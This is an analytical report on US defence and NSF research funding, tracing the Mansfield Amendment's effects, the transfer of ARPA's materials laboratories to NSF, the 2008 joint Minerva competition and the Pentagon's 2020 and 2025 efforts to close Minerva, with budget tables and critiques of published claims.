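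Ordinary budget cuts probably did more damage than the amendment. Lee DuBridge, President Nixon's science adviser, said that the Pentagon's money for university research had fallen by roughly $20 million between fiscal 1969 and 1970. In Physics Today's *DuBridge, McElroy, Daddario Comment on Budget Prospects*, he guessed that projects affected by the amendment made up about $5 million of that. Grant Hansen, the Air Force's research chief, said that the Air Force had to cut far more than section 203 required, so it used the section's relevance test mainly to decide which programmes to cut. It also considered stopping irrelevant projects that ran on money from earlier years, which the law did not cover. Counting only the disqualified projects therefore understates the amendment's effect.

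### Did NSF replace what other agencies dropped?

William McElroy, NSF's director since 1969, said in April 1970 that there was "no planned direct lateral transfer of support" from other agencies. Researchers who lost Pentagon grants would have to compete on the same terms as everybody else. In this report's terms, this was cancellation and reapplication. NSF asked for some extra money to deal with the new applicants, and members of Congress wanted to give it more.

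The table compares the proposals with the amount of academic research that other agencies were dropping. The fiscal 1971 figures come from Physics Today's report on the House and Senate proposals, and the fiscal 1972 figures come from its *Budget outlook bright or dim, depending on your viewpoint* (April 1971).

| Proposal | Research dropped ($ million) | NSF money to replace it ($ million) | Share replaced |
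|---|---|---|---|
| Nixon administration, fiscal 1971 | at least 57.9 | 10 | at most 17% |
| House science committee, fiscal 1971 | at least 57.9 | 20 | at most 35% |
| Senator Edward Kennedy, fiscal 1971 | at least 57.9 | 40 | at most 69% |
| Nixon administration, fiscal 1972 | 80 to 90 | 40 | 44 to 50% |

These figures cover more than the Mansfield Amendment, because the Atomic Energy Commission and NASA were also dropping university research, mostly to save money. The third column lists requests and recommendations, and Congress often gave NSF less. For fiscal 1970, the president asked for about $500 million for the whole agency, and Congress appropriated $438 million.

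NSF's grants for individual research projects came to $174.6 million in fiscal 1971, $13 million more than the year before but slightly less than in 1969. The 1969 total included about $9 million for research ships that NSF later counted elsewhere. Without that money, grants rose slightly from 1969 to 1971, before adjusting for inflation. McElroy admitted in the annual report that some of the increase "merely compensated" for what other agencies had been forced to drop.

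Social science did better than most fields. NSF's social science grants rose from $15.4 million in fiscal 1970 to $17.4 million in 1971, and the budget for 1972 proposed $27.5 million. McElroy had thought the amendment might affect more social science projects than physics projects, so part of this money may have gone to scholars who had lost Pentagon grants. But the administration also wanted research on the immediate needs of American society, and was willing to favour the social sciences over physics to get it. A political scientist who had studied coups for the Air Force could apply for the new money, but NSF had not requested it to continue that work.

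### What NSF gave up in return

NSF's larger budget for fiscal 1972 was part of a bargain, according to George Mazuzan's *The National Science Foundation: A Brief History* (1994), an official account by the agency's historian. The White House budget office told McElroy that NSF could have another $100 million if it set up a major programme of applied research on national problems. About half of the increase would pay for that programme, and the rest would help NSF cope with the consequences of the Mansfield Amendment. In exchange, NSF agreed to phase out its grants for building up universities and much of its support for science education.

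Mazuzan dates the offer to late December 1971, which must be a slip for December 1970, because Physics Today described the resulting budget in April 1971 on matching terms. The applied programme, Research Applied to National Needs (RANN), would grow from $34 million to $81 million, and NSF had set aside $40 million for research that other agencies had dropped. Mazuzan also writes that the amendment ordered NSF to provide the basic research that the Pentagon could no longer fund, but neither section 203 nor its 1970 replacement contained such an order.

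The money for dropped research came with substantial cuts elsewhere in NSF's budget. NSF ended its Science Development Program, which had received $20 million in fiscal 1971 and had given more than $200 million to 100 colleges and universities since 1964. It also abolished postdoctoral fellowships, and proposed to cut graduate fellowships and traineeships from $28.3 million to $20 million and general grants to institutions from $14.5 million to $12 million. The three cuts with published figures add up to $30.8 million, about three-quarters of the $40 million for dropped research. Much of the gain to established researchers was therefore matched by losses to students and to universities trying to catch up. Edward David, who had succeeded DuBridge as science adviser, disagreed that students would lose, because he expected the bigger research grants to pay for more of them than before.

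RANN began as a small programme with $6 million in fiscal 1970 and eventually received nearly $500 million. NSF organised it around problems such as pollution, transport, energy and city life, whereas its usual programmes followed academic disciplines. One of RANN's four divisions dealt with social systems and human resources, so the programme employed social scientists, but on domestic subjects. Many academics and most of NSF's own staff feared that RANN would take money from basic science. McElroy and his successor, Guyford Stever, answered that much of the work was basic research in support of the applied projects. NSF began to break up the programme in 1975, sent most of its energy research to a new energy agency, and closed the rest in 1978.

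The bargain shows a risk in moving research to a general science funder. The Pentagon's withdrawal gave NSF a reason to ask for more money, but the budget office decided how NSF would spend the increase, and it cared more about pollution and a weak economy than about the projects the Pentagon had dropped.

### Did $300 million of research move to NSF?

Nicholas Evans, who studies security and new technology at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, gives a more dramatic account in *Don't Shutter The Minerva Initiative*, a Breaking Defense article opposing an earlier attempt to close the Pentagon's social science programme. He writes that a 1973 amendment by Mansfield restricted DARPA to research with direct military applications. As a result, he says, more than $300 million of research, including all of DARPA's social science, moved to NSF, where it "just languished" because NSF got no additional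 funding.

The $300 million figure cannot be right for the years around the amendment. It is 34 times the fiscal 1970 funding for all the projects that the services disqualified. Congress authorised only $450.2 million that year for all research and development at ARPA and the other defence agencies outside the three services. NSF could not have absorbed $300 million either, since its fiscal 1972 request for research projects across all the sciences was $257.8 million.

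Evans gives no source for the figure. Most likely he, or somebody he relied on, saw Mansfield's $311 million and mistook it for the amount that moved. It was the Pentagon's planned spending on academic research, which Mansfield wanted to reduce. The article also misstates $11.4 million as 0.2 per cent of a $103 billion budget, when the correct share is about 0.01 per cent.

The 1973 date also looks wrong. The notes in the *2013 US Code* (2013) trace the rule on military relevance to section 204 of the October 1970 act and do not cite a 1973 law as its basis. Congress may still have attached some restriction to a spending bill in 1973, since one-year measures need not appear in the code. Any such restriction would have repeated or tightened the 1970 rule.

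GAO found that ARPA kept every project in 1970, including all 15 behavioural ones. The agency may have dropped some of them later. The Pentagon's spending on foreign-affairs research more than halved between fiscal 1970 and 1974, and ARPA's projects on war and alliances probably account for some of that drop. In 1970 and 1971, Physics Today covered quite closely the programmes that NSF was picking up, but it did not mention any behavioural research from ARPA. The evidence fits a gradual decline, as grants ran out without being renewed, much better than a transfer.

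Evans is right that NSF did not get enough money to replace what other agencies dropped. He is wrong that it got none.

### The laboratories that did move

ARPA handed one large programme, in materials science, to NSF. In 1960 it had signed contracts with Cornell, Northwestern and the University of Pennsylvania for "interdisciplinary laboratories", where physicists, chemists and engineers would share expensive equipment. Nine more universities followed, according to DARPA's *Materials Science*. At their peak in 1969 the laboratories supported 600 professors and 2,385 graduate students.

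Physics Today's *NSF may pick up ARPA's interdisciplinary laboratories*, from February 1971, describes the negotiations. The programme had cost ARPA an average of $17 million a year. NSF would take over about $12.8 million of this, to pay for the research groups and shared facilities such as those for growing crystals. ARPA would keep about $4 million, mainly to continue some research of its own but also to cover building costs. Together, the two agencies would spend almost as much as before.

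ARPA had several reasons to give up the laboratories. Its spokesman said that it liked to start a field, get it growing and then get out, and officials had discussed moving the laboratories five or six years earlier. Money was tight, and Congress had said that it wanted NSF to support a larger share of basic research. The laboratories were also hard to defend under section 203, because ARPA could show that a whole laboratory was useful to the military but could not easily show this for each professor in it. The National Academies' *The Overall Context of the Materials Research Science and Engineering Centers Program* overstates the role of the amendment, which it misdates to fiscal 1968, when it says that the amendment made the move compulsory. ARPA had passed all its projects in the 1970 review, and the test had become much weaker by the time the laboratories moved.

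The transfer worked because NSF requested the $12.8 million as a separate line in its budget, so the laboratories did not have to compete for it with thousands of other applicants. The Pentagon's budget also did not have to shrink by the same amount. Physics Today pointed out that the Pentagon could in principle spend the savings on other basic research.

NSF took over in 1972 and renamed the programme the Materials Research Laboratories. It gave each laboratory a block grant to divide among its researchers and created a new division to manage the field. The National Academies believe this encouraged closer teamwork than ARPA's system had. But *Data on US Materials Research Laboratories* cites a survey in which industrial leaders were unimpressed by how most of the laboratories worked across disciplines or with companies, and notes that NSF dropped the word "interdisciplinary" from the name.

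A 1978 evaluation that NSF commissioned from the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, gives some support to both sides. It found that universities with these laboratories had better staff and equipment for materials research than those without, and produced more than their share of the most important achievements. But their papers were not clearly better than those from ordinary project grants, and their research was no more interdisciplinary.

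The programme lasted more than two decades under NSF on a smaller scale, a gentler decline than most social scientists who lost Pentagon grants in 1970 faced. By 1993 ten laboratories shared about $29 million a year. Consumer prices were roughly three and a half times their 1972 level, so this bought about a third less than the original $12.8 million. Between 1994 and 1996 NSF closed the laboratories or converted them into a larger number of smaller centres.

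The National Magnet Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a harder transition. Its Air Force funding had been about $2.5 million a year and had already fallen to $2.1 million when the Air Force decided to stop paying in June 1971. NSF asked for $1.8 million to keep the laboratory open. The laboratory moved as a unit and had its own place in the budget, but it still lost more than a quarter of its earlier income.

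Civilian agencies also took over some of the military's funding for radio telescopes. The Air Force had paid for all of the Haystack antenna in Massachusetts, but by fiscal 1971 NSF and NASA were splitting the cost. At the Owens Valley Observatory in California, the Navy cut its funding from $425,000 to about $295,000 in a year while NSF raised its funding from $190,000 to $300,000, so the observatory lost only about $20,000.

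### Why social science was harder to move

Officials can easily transfer a laboratory or a telescope between agencies because it is a single budget item with a known annual cost. If the money stops, an expensive machine stands idle, and its university and members of Congress know what they stand to lose. The twelve materials laboratories also formed a group with long-term funding and a shared interest in keeping it, a feature that *From Materials Science to Nanotechnology* treats as the programme's main innovation. The Air Force's study of protest was one of nearly 1,900 projects and, at $57,000 a year, was too small for any official to negotiate over with the budget office.

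The receiving agency and the political priorities of the time also mattered. NSF already supported physics and chemistry on a large scale and had staff who understood the laboratories' work. The State Department, which reviewers named as the proper home for research on foreign conflict, had almost no research budget. The SSRC's *The Effect of Sponsorship upon Social Science Research* argues that current social priorities affect support for the social sciences more directly than support for the natural sciences. In 1971 those priorities helped economists and sociologists who worked on American cities, but did little for those who studied insurgency.

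ARPA's willingness to give up a project mattered as well as the project's size. Its computer project for behavioural scientists resembled the materials laboratories in most respects. The work was useful to many fields, two universities backed it, and GAO had named NSF as a suitable sponsor. At $9.6 million over several years, it would have been large enough to justify its own line in NSF's budget. But ARPA was still defending the computer project, whereas it wanted to give up the laboratories.

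## Can a civilian agency choose research that a defence ministry pays for?

Since 1968, the law had allowed the Pentagon to pose its research questions openly through the National Science Foundation (NSF). Forty years later, the two agencies tried something close to this in the first round of the Minerva Research Initiative.

Robert Gates, the US defence secretary, announced the Minerva Initiative on 14 April 2008 in a speech to the Association of American Universities. The United States was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Gates said that governments had made too many mistakes by not understanding the countries they dealt with. Thomas Mahnken, a Pentagon official who helped design the programme, says in the Stimson Center's *The Origins of the Minerva Initiative* that some of his colleagues had wanted a new research centre, modelled on the RAND Corporation, to study Islam and China.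 Gates thought it would cost too much and that Congress would probably refuse. He had been president of Texas A&M University, and a federal grant had supported his graduate work on Russia, so paying universities was a natural choice for him.

Minerva was also cheap. That May, Mahnken told reporters that in social science "2 or 3 million dollars actually goes a long way". Even so, the House and Senate armed services committees rejected the Pentagon's first request to shift money into the programme. According to Inside Defense, they approved a second request but told the Pentagon to pay for Minerva from its basic research budget (6.1) and to build up its own staff's ability to do such work.

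Two offices under the Secretary of Defense ran Minerva. The research office was responsible for scientific merit and supplied most of the money, while the policy office was responsible for usefulness. The Army, Navy and Air Force research offices contributed about a third of the funds and managed the grants, but had little say in choosing them until 2017. The National Academies found that this caused some discontent, because the topics that basic researchers value often have no obvious relevance to current policy.

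### What the anthropologists asked for

Anthropologists were already arguing about the military when Gates spoke. The Army's Human Terrain System placed social scientists with combat units in Iraq and Afghanistan, and in November 2007 the American Anthropological Association's board had formally discouraged members from joining it.

The association's president, Setha Low, wrote to the White House budget office in May 2008. The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Anthropology Association Urges Government to Tread Cautiously With 'Minerva' Project* quotes her view that it was "of paramount importance" for anthropologists to study the roots of terrorism. But she wanted the funding and management to come from NSF, the National Institutes of Health and the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds scholarship in history, languages and philosophy.

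Her reasons were mostly about quality, according to the American Anthropological Association's *AAA Responds to Proposed Minerva Consortium* (2008). The civilian agencies had spent decades building a pool of respected reviewers. The Pentagon had no such pool in anthropology, so it might fund people who did not know the discipline's standards. It might also miss leading scholars who had never applied for defence money.

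Low was asking for something close to a transfer with funds. The Pentagon offered a joint programme in which it kept the budget and NSF ran a competition. Mahnken's account suggests that this idea predated the anthropologists' letter, although both the National Academies and an essay by the Social Science Research Council present the offer as a response to the anthropologists. He says that talks with university leaders in January 2008, four months before the letter, had already pointed to two tracks, one run by the Pentagon and one by NSF. He was writing long afterwards and had reason to make the plan look deliberate, but a congressional hearing held a week after Gates's speech gives his account some support. Several speakers there called for closer ties between the Pentagon and NSF on security research.

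The letter may still have made it harder for the Pentagon to neglect the NSF track. In June the Pentagon issued its own call for proposals, which did not mention NSF. The American Anthropological Association (2008) complained that the call used the review process it had warned against. Within about a month the Pentagon and NSF signed a memorandum of understanding.

### How the joint competition worked

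The memorandum ran for three years and committed the agencies to cooperate on the call for proposals and on choosing reviewers and winners. The National Science Foundation published the call, *Social and Behavioral Dimensions of National Security, Conflict, and Cooperation* (NSF 08-594), on 30 July 2008. The Pentagon was to provide all of the funding, up to $8 million.

The two agencies together set four topics: terrorist organisations and ideologies, the strategic effects of religious and cultural change, life under authoritarian regimes, and new approaches to security and conflict. Three closely followed topics in the Pentagon's own call but were worded more loosely. The Pentagon asked about religious change "within the Islamic world", but NSF accepted any region. On terrorism, the Pentagon wanted research that could help change the beliefs that lead people to form militant cells, while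 NSF asked how such groups work and why people support them. The section on authoritarian regimes particularly encouraged work on Iraq under Saddam Hussein, whose captured records the Pentagon wanted scholars to use, so the essay from the Social Science Research Council goes a little too far when it says that NSF's topics avoided naming regions.

Applicants sent NSF a letter of intent by the end of September and a full proposal by the end of October. An NSF programme officer picked the reviewers, usually three to ten outside experts per proposal. The Pentagon could suggest panel members. Reviewers applied NSF's two usual tests and also judged how well a proposal served the goals of the joint competition. This third test gave the sponsor's purposes some weight even when every reviewer was an academic.

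The programme officer then made a recommendation to an NSF division director, and an NSF grants officer issued the award. In the call's description of this procedure, no Pentagon official approves or vetoes a project. But the call also states that awards would follow the recommendations of an "NSF/DoD review process", and the memorandum promised cooperation in choosing winners. Neither passage specifies who would prevail if the agencies disagreed. NSF formally made the final decision, but the Pentagon had little need for a formal veto because it supplied the whole budget.

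Winners received ordinary NSF grants and reported to NSF. They had to attend a yearly meeting in Washington, where the sponsors hoped they would become a "community of security science researchers". All the work was unclassified.

The memorandum also allowed the Pentagon to help pay for good proposals that arrived through NSF's regular social science programmes. According to a Social Science Research Council essay, an NSF official explained in August 2008 that researchers could refuse the Pentagon's share. The essay adds that the joint competition would then cover the full cost. That would not have helped researchers who objected to Pentagon money, since the Pentagon paid for the joint competition too. The official more likely meant that NSF's own budget would cover the cost.

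### Two competitions compared

NSF told applicants that its competition and the Pentagon's were "independent and separate". A researcher could enter both with the same proposal but could accept money from only one.

| | Pentagon's own track | NSF track |
|---|---|---|
| Call published | June 2008 | 30 July 2008 |
| Money offered | up to $50 million over five years | up to $8 million |
| Final decision | senior Pentagon officials | NSF, in cooperation with the Pentagon |
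| Proposals | 211 | nearly 240 |
| Awards | 7 | 18 |
| Average award | up to $7.1 million | about $0.44 million |
| Awards announced | December 2008 | 2 October 2009 |

*A Closer Look at the Pentagon's 'Minerva Initiative'* (2008) gives the Pentagon's figures for proposals and awards. The number of NSF proposals is an estimate, the "nearly 450" that Mahnken gives for both tracks minus the Pentagon's 211. Comparing success rates would be a mistake, because the 211 were probably short outlines, whereas NSF wanted full proposals from the start.

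Inside Defense reported that NSF's $8 million went to 19 social scientists, while the National Academies count 18 grants. Both may be right, since two people can lead one grant. The same article wrongly attributed the Pentagon's seven awards to NSF. A villager or official abroad was unlikely to distinguish the two tracks if a specialist defence publication could not.

The National Academies list the titles of the 18 grants. Three were for workshops, including one on how rival armies merge after a civil war. The rest included studies of politics inside dictatorships, experiments on bargaining in conflicts, and a project on whether river treaties prevent wars over water. Southern Illinois University (2009) announced that a group including political scientists, computer scientists and linguists would study conflict in India for two years under the same competition. The group planned to apply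 its model to other conflicts if it worked.

Mahnken considered the NSF track critical to Minerva because it gave the Pentagon access to scholars who were wary of dealing with it directly. The list gives only modest support for this. Of the 18 people named as leading the grants, 13 were political scientists or economists, whose disciplines had been far less hostile to the Pentagon than anthropology. None was an anthropologist, although anthropologists had asked for NSF's involvement. The Pentagon's own seven awards included one led by a scholar trained in anthropology, Mark Woodward of Arizona State University, who studied Muslim arguments against extremism. Anthropologists may have worked on the NSF projects in lesser roles, and some political scientists are also wary of the Pentagon.

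### Why some critics were not satisfied

NSF officials saw no problem with the arrangement. They pointed out that national defence was one of the purposes in NSF's founding law, and said the Pentagon's money would simply allow more social science. COSSA, which lobbies for the social sciences, reports this view without dissent in *NSF and DOD Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2008).

The Network of Concerned Anthropologists, a smaller and more radical group than the association, did dissent. Its members had pledged not to do covert work or work in occupied countries. *Anthropologists Express Concern Over Government Plan to Support Military-Related Research* (Jackson 2008) printed the statement the group wrote after Gates's speech and before the agreement with NSF. Several of the group's questions were about procedure. They asked who would judge the proposals, whether officers or Pentagon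 civilians would take part, and whether the programme would turn away Chinese or Syrian students, or scholars who had criticised the government. Handing the competition to NSF answered most of these questions fairly well.

The network also asked why the Pentagon should decide which research was most needed, and argued that the Pentagon's topics encouraged Americans to see China as an enemy and to connect Islam with violence. It feared that military money would draw scholars and students away from other fields, as it believed had happened in physics and engineering. An NSF panel could not address either concern, because it judged proposals only after the agencies had fixed the topics and the amount of funding. The network was still objecting after NSF published its call for proposals, according to a Washington Post report that the political science blog Duck of Minerva quoted.

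In its essay, the Social Science Research Council also worried about NSF itself. If the Pentagon could pick ordinary NSF proposals and offer to share the cost, any social scientist who applied to NSF might end up in a defence programme without seeking it. The Council said the whole agency could, in a sense, become part of the Pentagon's effort. That seems exaggerated for $8 million, and the right to refuse would have protected applicants who knew about it. But the concern is real for researchers abroad, who could not truthfully call a mixed grant civilian money.

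The same essay makes the more practical point that a list of named subjects tends to reflect the last crisis, whichever agency issues it, and that generous funding for those subjects can reduce the expertise available for the next one. Russia and Georgia went to war in August 2008, while applicants were preparing their proposals, and neither track had a topic that clearly covered such a conflict, apart from the catch-all heading of "new approaches".

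### Why the Pentagon kept its own track

In May 2008, Mahnken explained why the Pentagon would not give NSF the whole $58 million, even if NSF was better at reviewing social science. *Pentagon Seeks to Fund University Research in National Security* (Selby, 2008) reports him saying that the government already used NSF for social science, but Minerva was meant to close a gap between universities and the government. He said that the department lacked expertise it needed, and he hoped to pay for a new generation of scholars. In another interview that summer, he said that success would mean a Pentagon workforce with more varied academic backgrounds in ten years.

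This was a better argument than the claim that the Pentagon would choose better projects. NSF could pick an excellent study of Chinese weapons development, but its staff had no reason to introduce the author to the officers who follow the subject. John Foster had made a similar argument in 1969, when he called NSF an unnecessary middleman. The Pentagon also wanted large teams that would last for years, and already had a grant scheme for such research. In its call for proposals, it suggested $1 million to $1.5 million a year as a typical award, whereas NSF expected most of its awards to total no more than $500,000.

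The argument is weaker because the Pentagon's own track also seems to have built few lasting ties. Tai Ming Cheung, who leads the work on Chinese defence technology, won a second award in 2015, and Mahnken regards that research as one of Minerva's best results. But Cheung is the only one of the track's seven original leaders who appears again on the National Academies' list, which runs to 2017. The economist Eli Berman is the only one of the 18 from the NSF track who does. Repeat grants are a crude measure, since a scholar can brief officials for years without winning a second grant. On this evidence, though, neither track turned many newcomers into regular Pentagon researchers.

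### Why there was no second round

The memorandum was still in force when the agencies announced the first awards, and the Pentagon had said that it might continue or increase the $8 million in the second and third years. But the agencies never held another joint competition. The National Academies attribute this to their different ways of awarding and managing grants, which proved too challenging to combine in one programme.

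Elsewhere in their evaluation, the National Academies describe the two agencies' review procedures as similar, so the criteria for judging proposals were probably not the main obstacle.

The larger differences came before and after the review. At the Pentagon, senior officials made the final choice and could balance the list of projects against the department's needs, while at NSF the staff who ran the competition decided. After an award, an Army programme manager visited each project at least once, and the Navy and Air Force held week-long reviews where researchers presented their results. Grants on the NSF track followed NSF's rules, which required a written report each year, so Pentagon officials would meet the researchers they funded through NSF mainly at an annual conference.

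Speed may have mattered as well. The Pentagon made awards about six months after its call, while the joint competition took 14 months. National Science Foundation (2009) announced the results more than eleven months after the deadline for proposals, when the usual target is six. The National Academies do not blame the delay, and a first attempt is often slow. Mahnken, who considered the NSF track critical, had also left the Pentagon when the Bush administration ended in January 2009. Gates, who founded Minerva, stayed on as defence secretary under President Obama.

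The Pentagon had similar trouble internally. For nine years the Secretary's offices chose Minerva projects and handed them to programme managers in the services, some of whom would have chosen differently. In 2017 the Pentagon gave the services a part in every stage, but the Army's research office still left the partnership the following year. Having some people choose research and others manage it causes friction even within one department, so NSF's civilian status was probably only part of the difficulty.

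### Britain's radicalisation programme

In Britain a civilian funder was in charge from the beginning, and the dispute was worse. In 2006 the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), the country's main public funder of social science, prepared a programme called "Combating Terrorism by Countering Radicalisation" with the Foreign Office and the humanities research council. The Foreign Office is a mission agency, not a defence body, but its minister is also responsible for MI6, the foreign intelligence service.

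The councils approached selected academics instead of advertising an open competition. The brief focused on Islamist groups in particular parts of the world and included identifying their leading figures. Anthropologists protested that this was closer to intelligence work than to research. They said the programme assumed the government's view of how Islam and violence were connected, and would endanger scholars, including those not involved, because people abroad would mistake any British researcher for a spy. The councils withdrew the plan after the press reported it that October.

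The ESRC brought the subject back in 2007 as part of its existing research programme, New Security Challenges. The new call was open to all applicants. It was titled as a "critical reassessment" of radicalisation and violence, so scholars could question the idea of radicalisation itself and study violence that had no link to Islam. Some anthropologists still objected because the Foreign Office remained a sponsor.

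The ESRC's name had not prevented suspicion and may have increased it, since critics could say that the government was using a scholarly body as cover. The redesign helped because it changed the private invitations and the request for names, which had made the work look like spying. NSF's competition had an open call and broad questions from the start. It drew criticism too, but the agencies never had to withdraw it.

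### What a joint programme needs

A civilian agency can choose research that a defence ministry pays for, at least once. In the American competition, NSF attracted more than 200 proposals, judged them by its own procedure and awarded 18 grants for unclassified research on subjects that the Pentagon cared about. It helped that NSF controlled the reviews, and that the memorandum and the call publicly set out most of the steps before anybody applied.

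Keeping the arrangement going was harder, because NSF had none of its own money in it. When NSF took over the materials laboratories in 1972, it had a budget line and a division for them, so it had reasons to defend the programme. In 2009 it had neither for security research. The Pentagon also controlled a second competition, so it could do without the one with NSF.

The Pentagon also borrowed from NSF's approach. Its first call, in 2008, was for large teams, but its next, in 2011, also invited single researchers and small groups to apply for grants of typically $100,000 to $300,000 a year, about the size NSF had been offering. The Army's research office issued the 2011 call, and the Pentagon made the awards itself until it closed the programme in 2025.

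## Does the money follow the research?

Congress appropriates money to agencies, so the savings don't automatically go to NSF when the Pentagon stops funding social science. A law can also transfer a programme without transferring its budget. Between 1970 and 1972, NSF received only part of what other agencies had dropped.

### Two bills and two ceilings

Congress is supposed to pass twelve spending bills a year. The appropriations committees of the House and Senate divide the total among twelve subcommittees, and each subcommittee writes one bill within its share. Under the Congressional Budget Act of 1974, any member can object to a bill that exceeds its share.

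The defence subcommittee handles far more money than the one that funds NSF. In November 2026 Senate appropriators proposed $1.072 trillion for the Pentagon in fiscal 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). The bill that funds NSF also covers NASA and the Commerce and Justice departments. It totals $81.06 billion, which the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes as consistent with the bill's allocation.

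If the defence subcommittee removes $11.4 million of social science from the Pentagon's budget, its spending ceiling stays the same, so it can spend the money on drones instead. The subcommittee that funds NSF also keeps the same ceiling, so to give NSF an extra $11.4 million it must take the money from NASA, the FBI, the prisons or the Census Bureau, or from another part of NSF. The money follows the research only if the leaders of the full committee lower the first ceiling and raise the second, and few of them would renegotiate the ceilings for $11.4 million.

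Congress also set separate legal caps on defence and non-defence spending for most of the years from 2012 to 2021, and again in 2024 and 2025. NSF's budget fell almost entirely under the non-defence cap, so a saving at the Pentagon left no more room under that cap for NSF.

The defence and NSF budgets can also move in opposite directions. For fiscal 2027, President Trump requested nearly $1.5 trillion for defence, an increase of 44 per cent, and proposed cutting NSF from $8.8 billion to $4 billion, according to The Cipher Brief's *A Wartime Budget Without an Innovation Strategy*.

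### Legal routes between agencies

Under section 1532 of title 31 of the US Code, an agency may move money from one appropriation account to another only where a law allows it.

The most durable way to move the money is for Congress to cut the Pentagon's appropriation in one bill and raise NSF's in the other. The money then belongs to NSF, and the next year's negotiations start from NSF's higher figure.

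Congress can also use the defence appropriation act to order the Pentagon to transfer a stated sum to NSF. The sum counts against the defence ceiling, so the subcommittee that funds NSF doesn't have to find the money. Defence acts have for years moved money this way to a hospital near Chicago that the Navy shares with the Department of Veterans Affairs. But an appropriation act normally covers only one year, so Congress has to repeat the order in the next.

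The Pentagon can fund research through NSF without a new law. NSF's founding statute lets the head of another agency transfer research money to NSF, provided NSF uses it for the purpose Congress intended. The Economy Act of 1932 lets one agency pay another to do work for it. Both arrangements are voluntary, so the Pentagon can stop paying whenever it likes. The 2008 joint competition relied on voluntary payments from the Pentagon and ended after one round.

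Defence officials also have a "general transfer authority", which Congress renews each year. It covers only transfers between the Pentagon's own accounts, so they cannot use it to send money to NSF.

Even after money reaches NSF, the agency can move it out of social science. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* explains that Congress generally sets amounts for six large accounts and puts instructions about particular programmes either in the act or in the reports and statements that accompany it. The research directorates, from biology to social science, share a single account. Unless the act names an amount for social science, NSF's leaders can shift money from political science to quantum computing without this legally counting as a transfer. An instruction in an accompanying report carries political weight, but courts do not usually treat it as law.

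### How much is $11.4 million?

Minerva received $11.4 million in fiscal 2020, about 0.011 per cent of the Pentagon's $103 billion research and development budget. Breaking Defense incorrectly reported the share as 0.2 per cent.

The table compares the same $11.4 million with the budget of NSF's Directorate for Social, Behavioral and Economic Sciences. The 2024 figure comes from a budget appendix on govinfo, the government's publishing site, and the later figures come from the White House (2026) budget for NSF. None of these figures is adjusted for inflation.

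| Fiscal year | NSF social science obligations ($ million) | $11.4 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 299 | 3.8% |
| 2025 | 222 | 5.1% |
| 2026 (estimate) | 154 | 7.4% |
| 2027 (request) | 0 | none to compare |

NSF's own request gives a lower figure for 2025, $150 million, probably because it excludes the statistical centre, which is part of the directorate but which NSF intends to keep. On that basis, Minerva's share would be 7.6 per cent.

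Estimates of Minerva's size vary too. COSSA's *Administration Plans to Eliminate DOD Social Science Research Program* puts the regular contributions from the Navy, the Air Force and the Pentagon's Basic Research Office at about $13 million a year, and the National Academies reported $20 million to $22 million. At $22 million, Minerva would have taken more than 7 per cent of the directorate's budget even in 2024.

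So the same grants make up a share of NSF's social science budget at least 340 times as large as their share of the Pentagon's research budget. If NSF took them on in 2026 without new money, it would have to cut about one dollar in 13 from its other social science. The Senate could supply the $11.4 million by taking 0.014 per cent of the total in its bill for commerce, justice and science. Whether a transfer does harm depends mostly on whose budget the money comes from, and if NSF were told to "take over" the work, it would probably come from the social scientists NSF already funds.

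### The Pentagon tries to close Minerva

Being a tiny part of a huge budget might seem to make a programme safe. In practice it also made Minerva easy to cut.

In February 2020 the Pentagon proposed to end Minerva. Mark Esper, the defence secretary, had ordered a review of the "defence-wide" accounts, which pay for activities outside the armed services. The review produced more than $5 billion in proposed cuts, of which Minerva was one of the smallest. Esper said he wanted to match spending to the National Defense Strategy. Nicholas Evans, who held Minerva grants himself, gave another reason in Breaking Defense. He wrote that the under secretary in charge of research reportedly did not regard the work as science.

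COSSA explained that the Pentagon could close Minerva unless Congress stepped in, because the programme had no appropriation of its own. Most cuts in a president's budget, by contrast, are requests that Congress can ignore. The Pentagon planned to make no new awards from the 2019 competition and to end existing ones early.

The Pentagon said it would still make awards on only two topics, competition with rival powers and foreign "malign influence". Congress had added $2 million for research on the first in fiscal 2019 and another $2 million for the second in 2020. The awards would use only that money and contributions from the services, which together came to about a third of Minerva's budget. The closure plan therefore spared the money Congress had set aside for specific topics but cut most of the programme's other funding.

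By July the armed services committees of both chambers of Congress had drafted defence authorisation bills with $17 million for Minerva, almost 50 per cent more than it was receiving, according to Social Science Space's *Minerva Initiative Seems Likely to Avoid Untimely Death* (2020). Both drafts also required the Pentagon to report on how it would support the social sciences. Minerva survived, though the $17 million was mainly a warning to the Pentagon, because an authorisation act approves a programme without funding it.

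NSF was the safer home that year. The same presidential budget sought a cut of only 9 per cent to its social science directorate.

### The cancellation of March 2025

The second attempt succeeded in March 2025, when the Pentagon cancelled its whole social science portfolio of 91 studies, including Minerva. In a statement reprinted in Defence Leaders' *Pentagon Makes Cuts To Prioritise Technologies For Future Battlefield* (2025), officials gave saving money as one reason. They also cited President Trump's executive orders and two January messages from Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, and said research must now meet "pressing needs to develop and field advanced military capabilities".

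That test is much stricter than the law, which since 1970 has required only a potential connection between a project and the Pentagon's work. Nearly all the cancelled studies would have had one. Officials named ten of them, presumably those they thought hardest to defend. Several were about climate or migration, such as a study of how people in the African Sahel cope with climate hazards. But the ten also included research on how extremism spreads, on the stories people tell about wars, and on how military officers from different cultures think about time. The Pentagon adopted this narrow test of military relevance by itself in 2025, whereas in 1969 Congress had imposed one on a reluctant Pentagon.

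Evans replied in a second article for the same outlet, *Save the Minerva Research Initiative — Again*. He had a direct interest, because his team had lost three defence projects, including an Army study of AI policy. He dismissed the $30 million saving as trivial, since overruns on a single weapons project can reach tens of billions. The $30 million figure is plausible for one year, because his earlier article put the average Minerva project at about $400,000 a year, and 91 projects at that rate would cost $36 million. Evans also pointed out that the Pentagon had studied the strategic effects of climate change since 1990.

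Evans's argument about cost shows that the Pentagon could afford the research, but not that the research was worth funding. Officials who thought it useless would be right to cancel it however little it cost. Evans based his case for its usefulness on a 2020 National Academies review, which found that Minerva had produced good work on questions the Pentagon cared about. The Pentagon's statement offered no assessment of the 91 studies to counter that finding.

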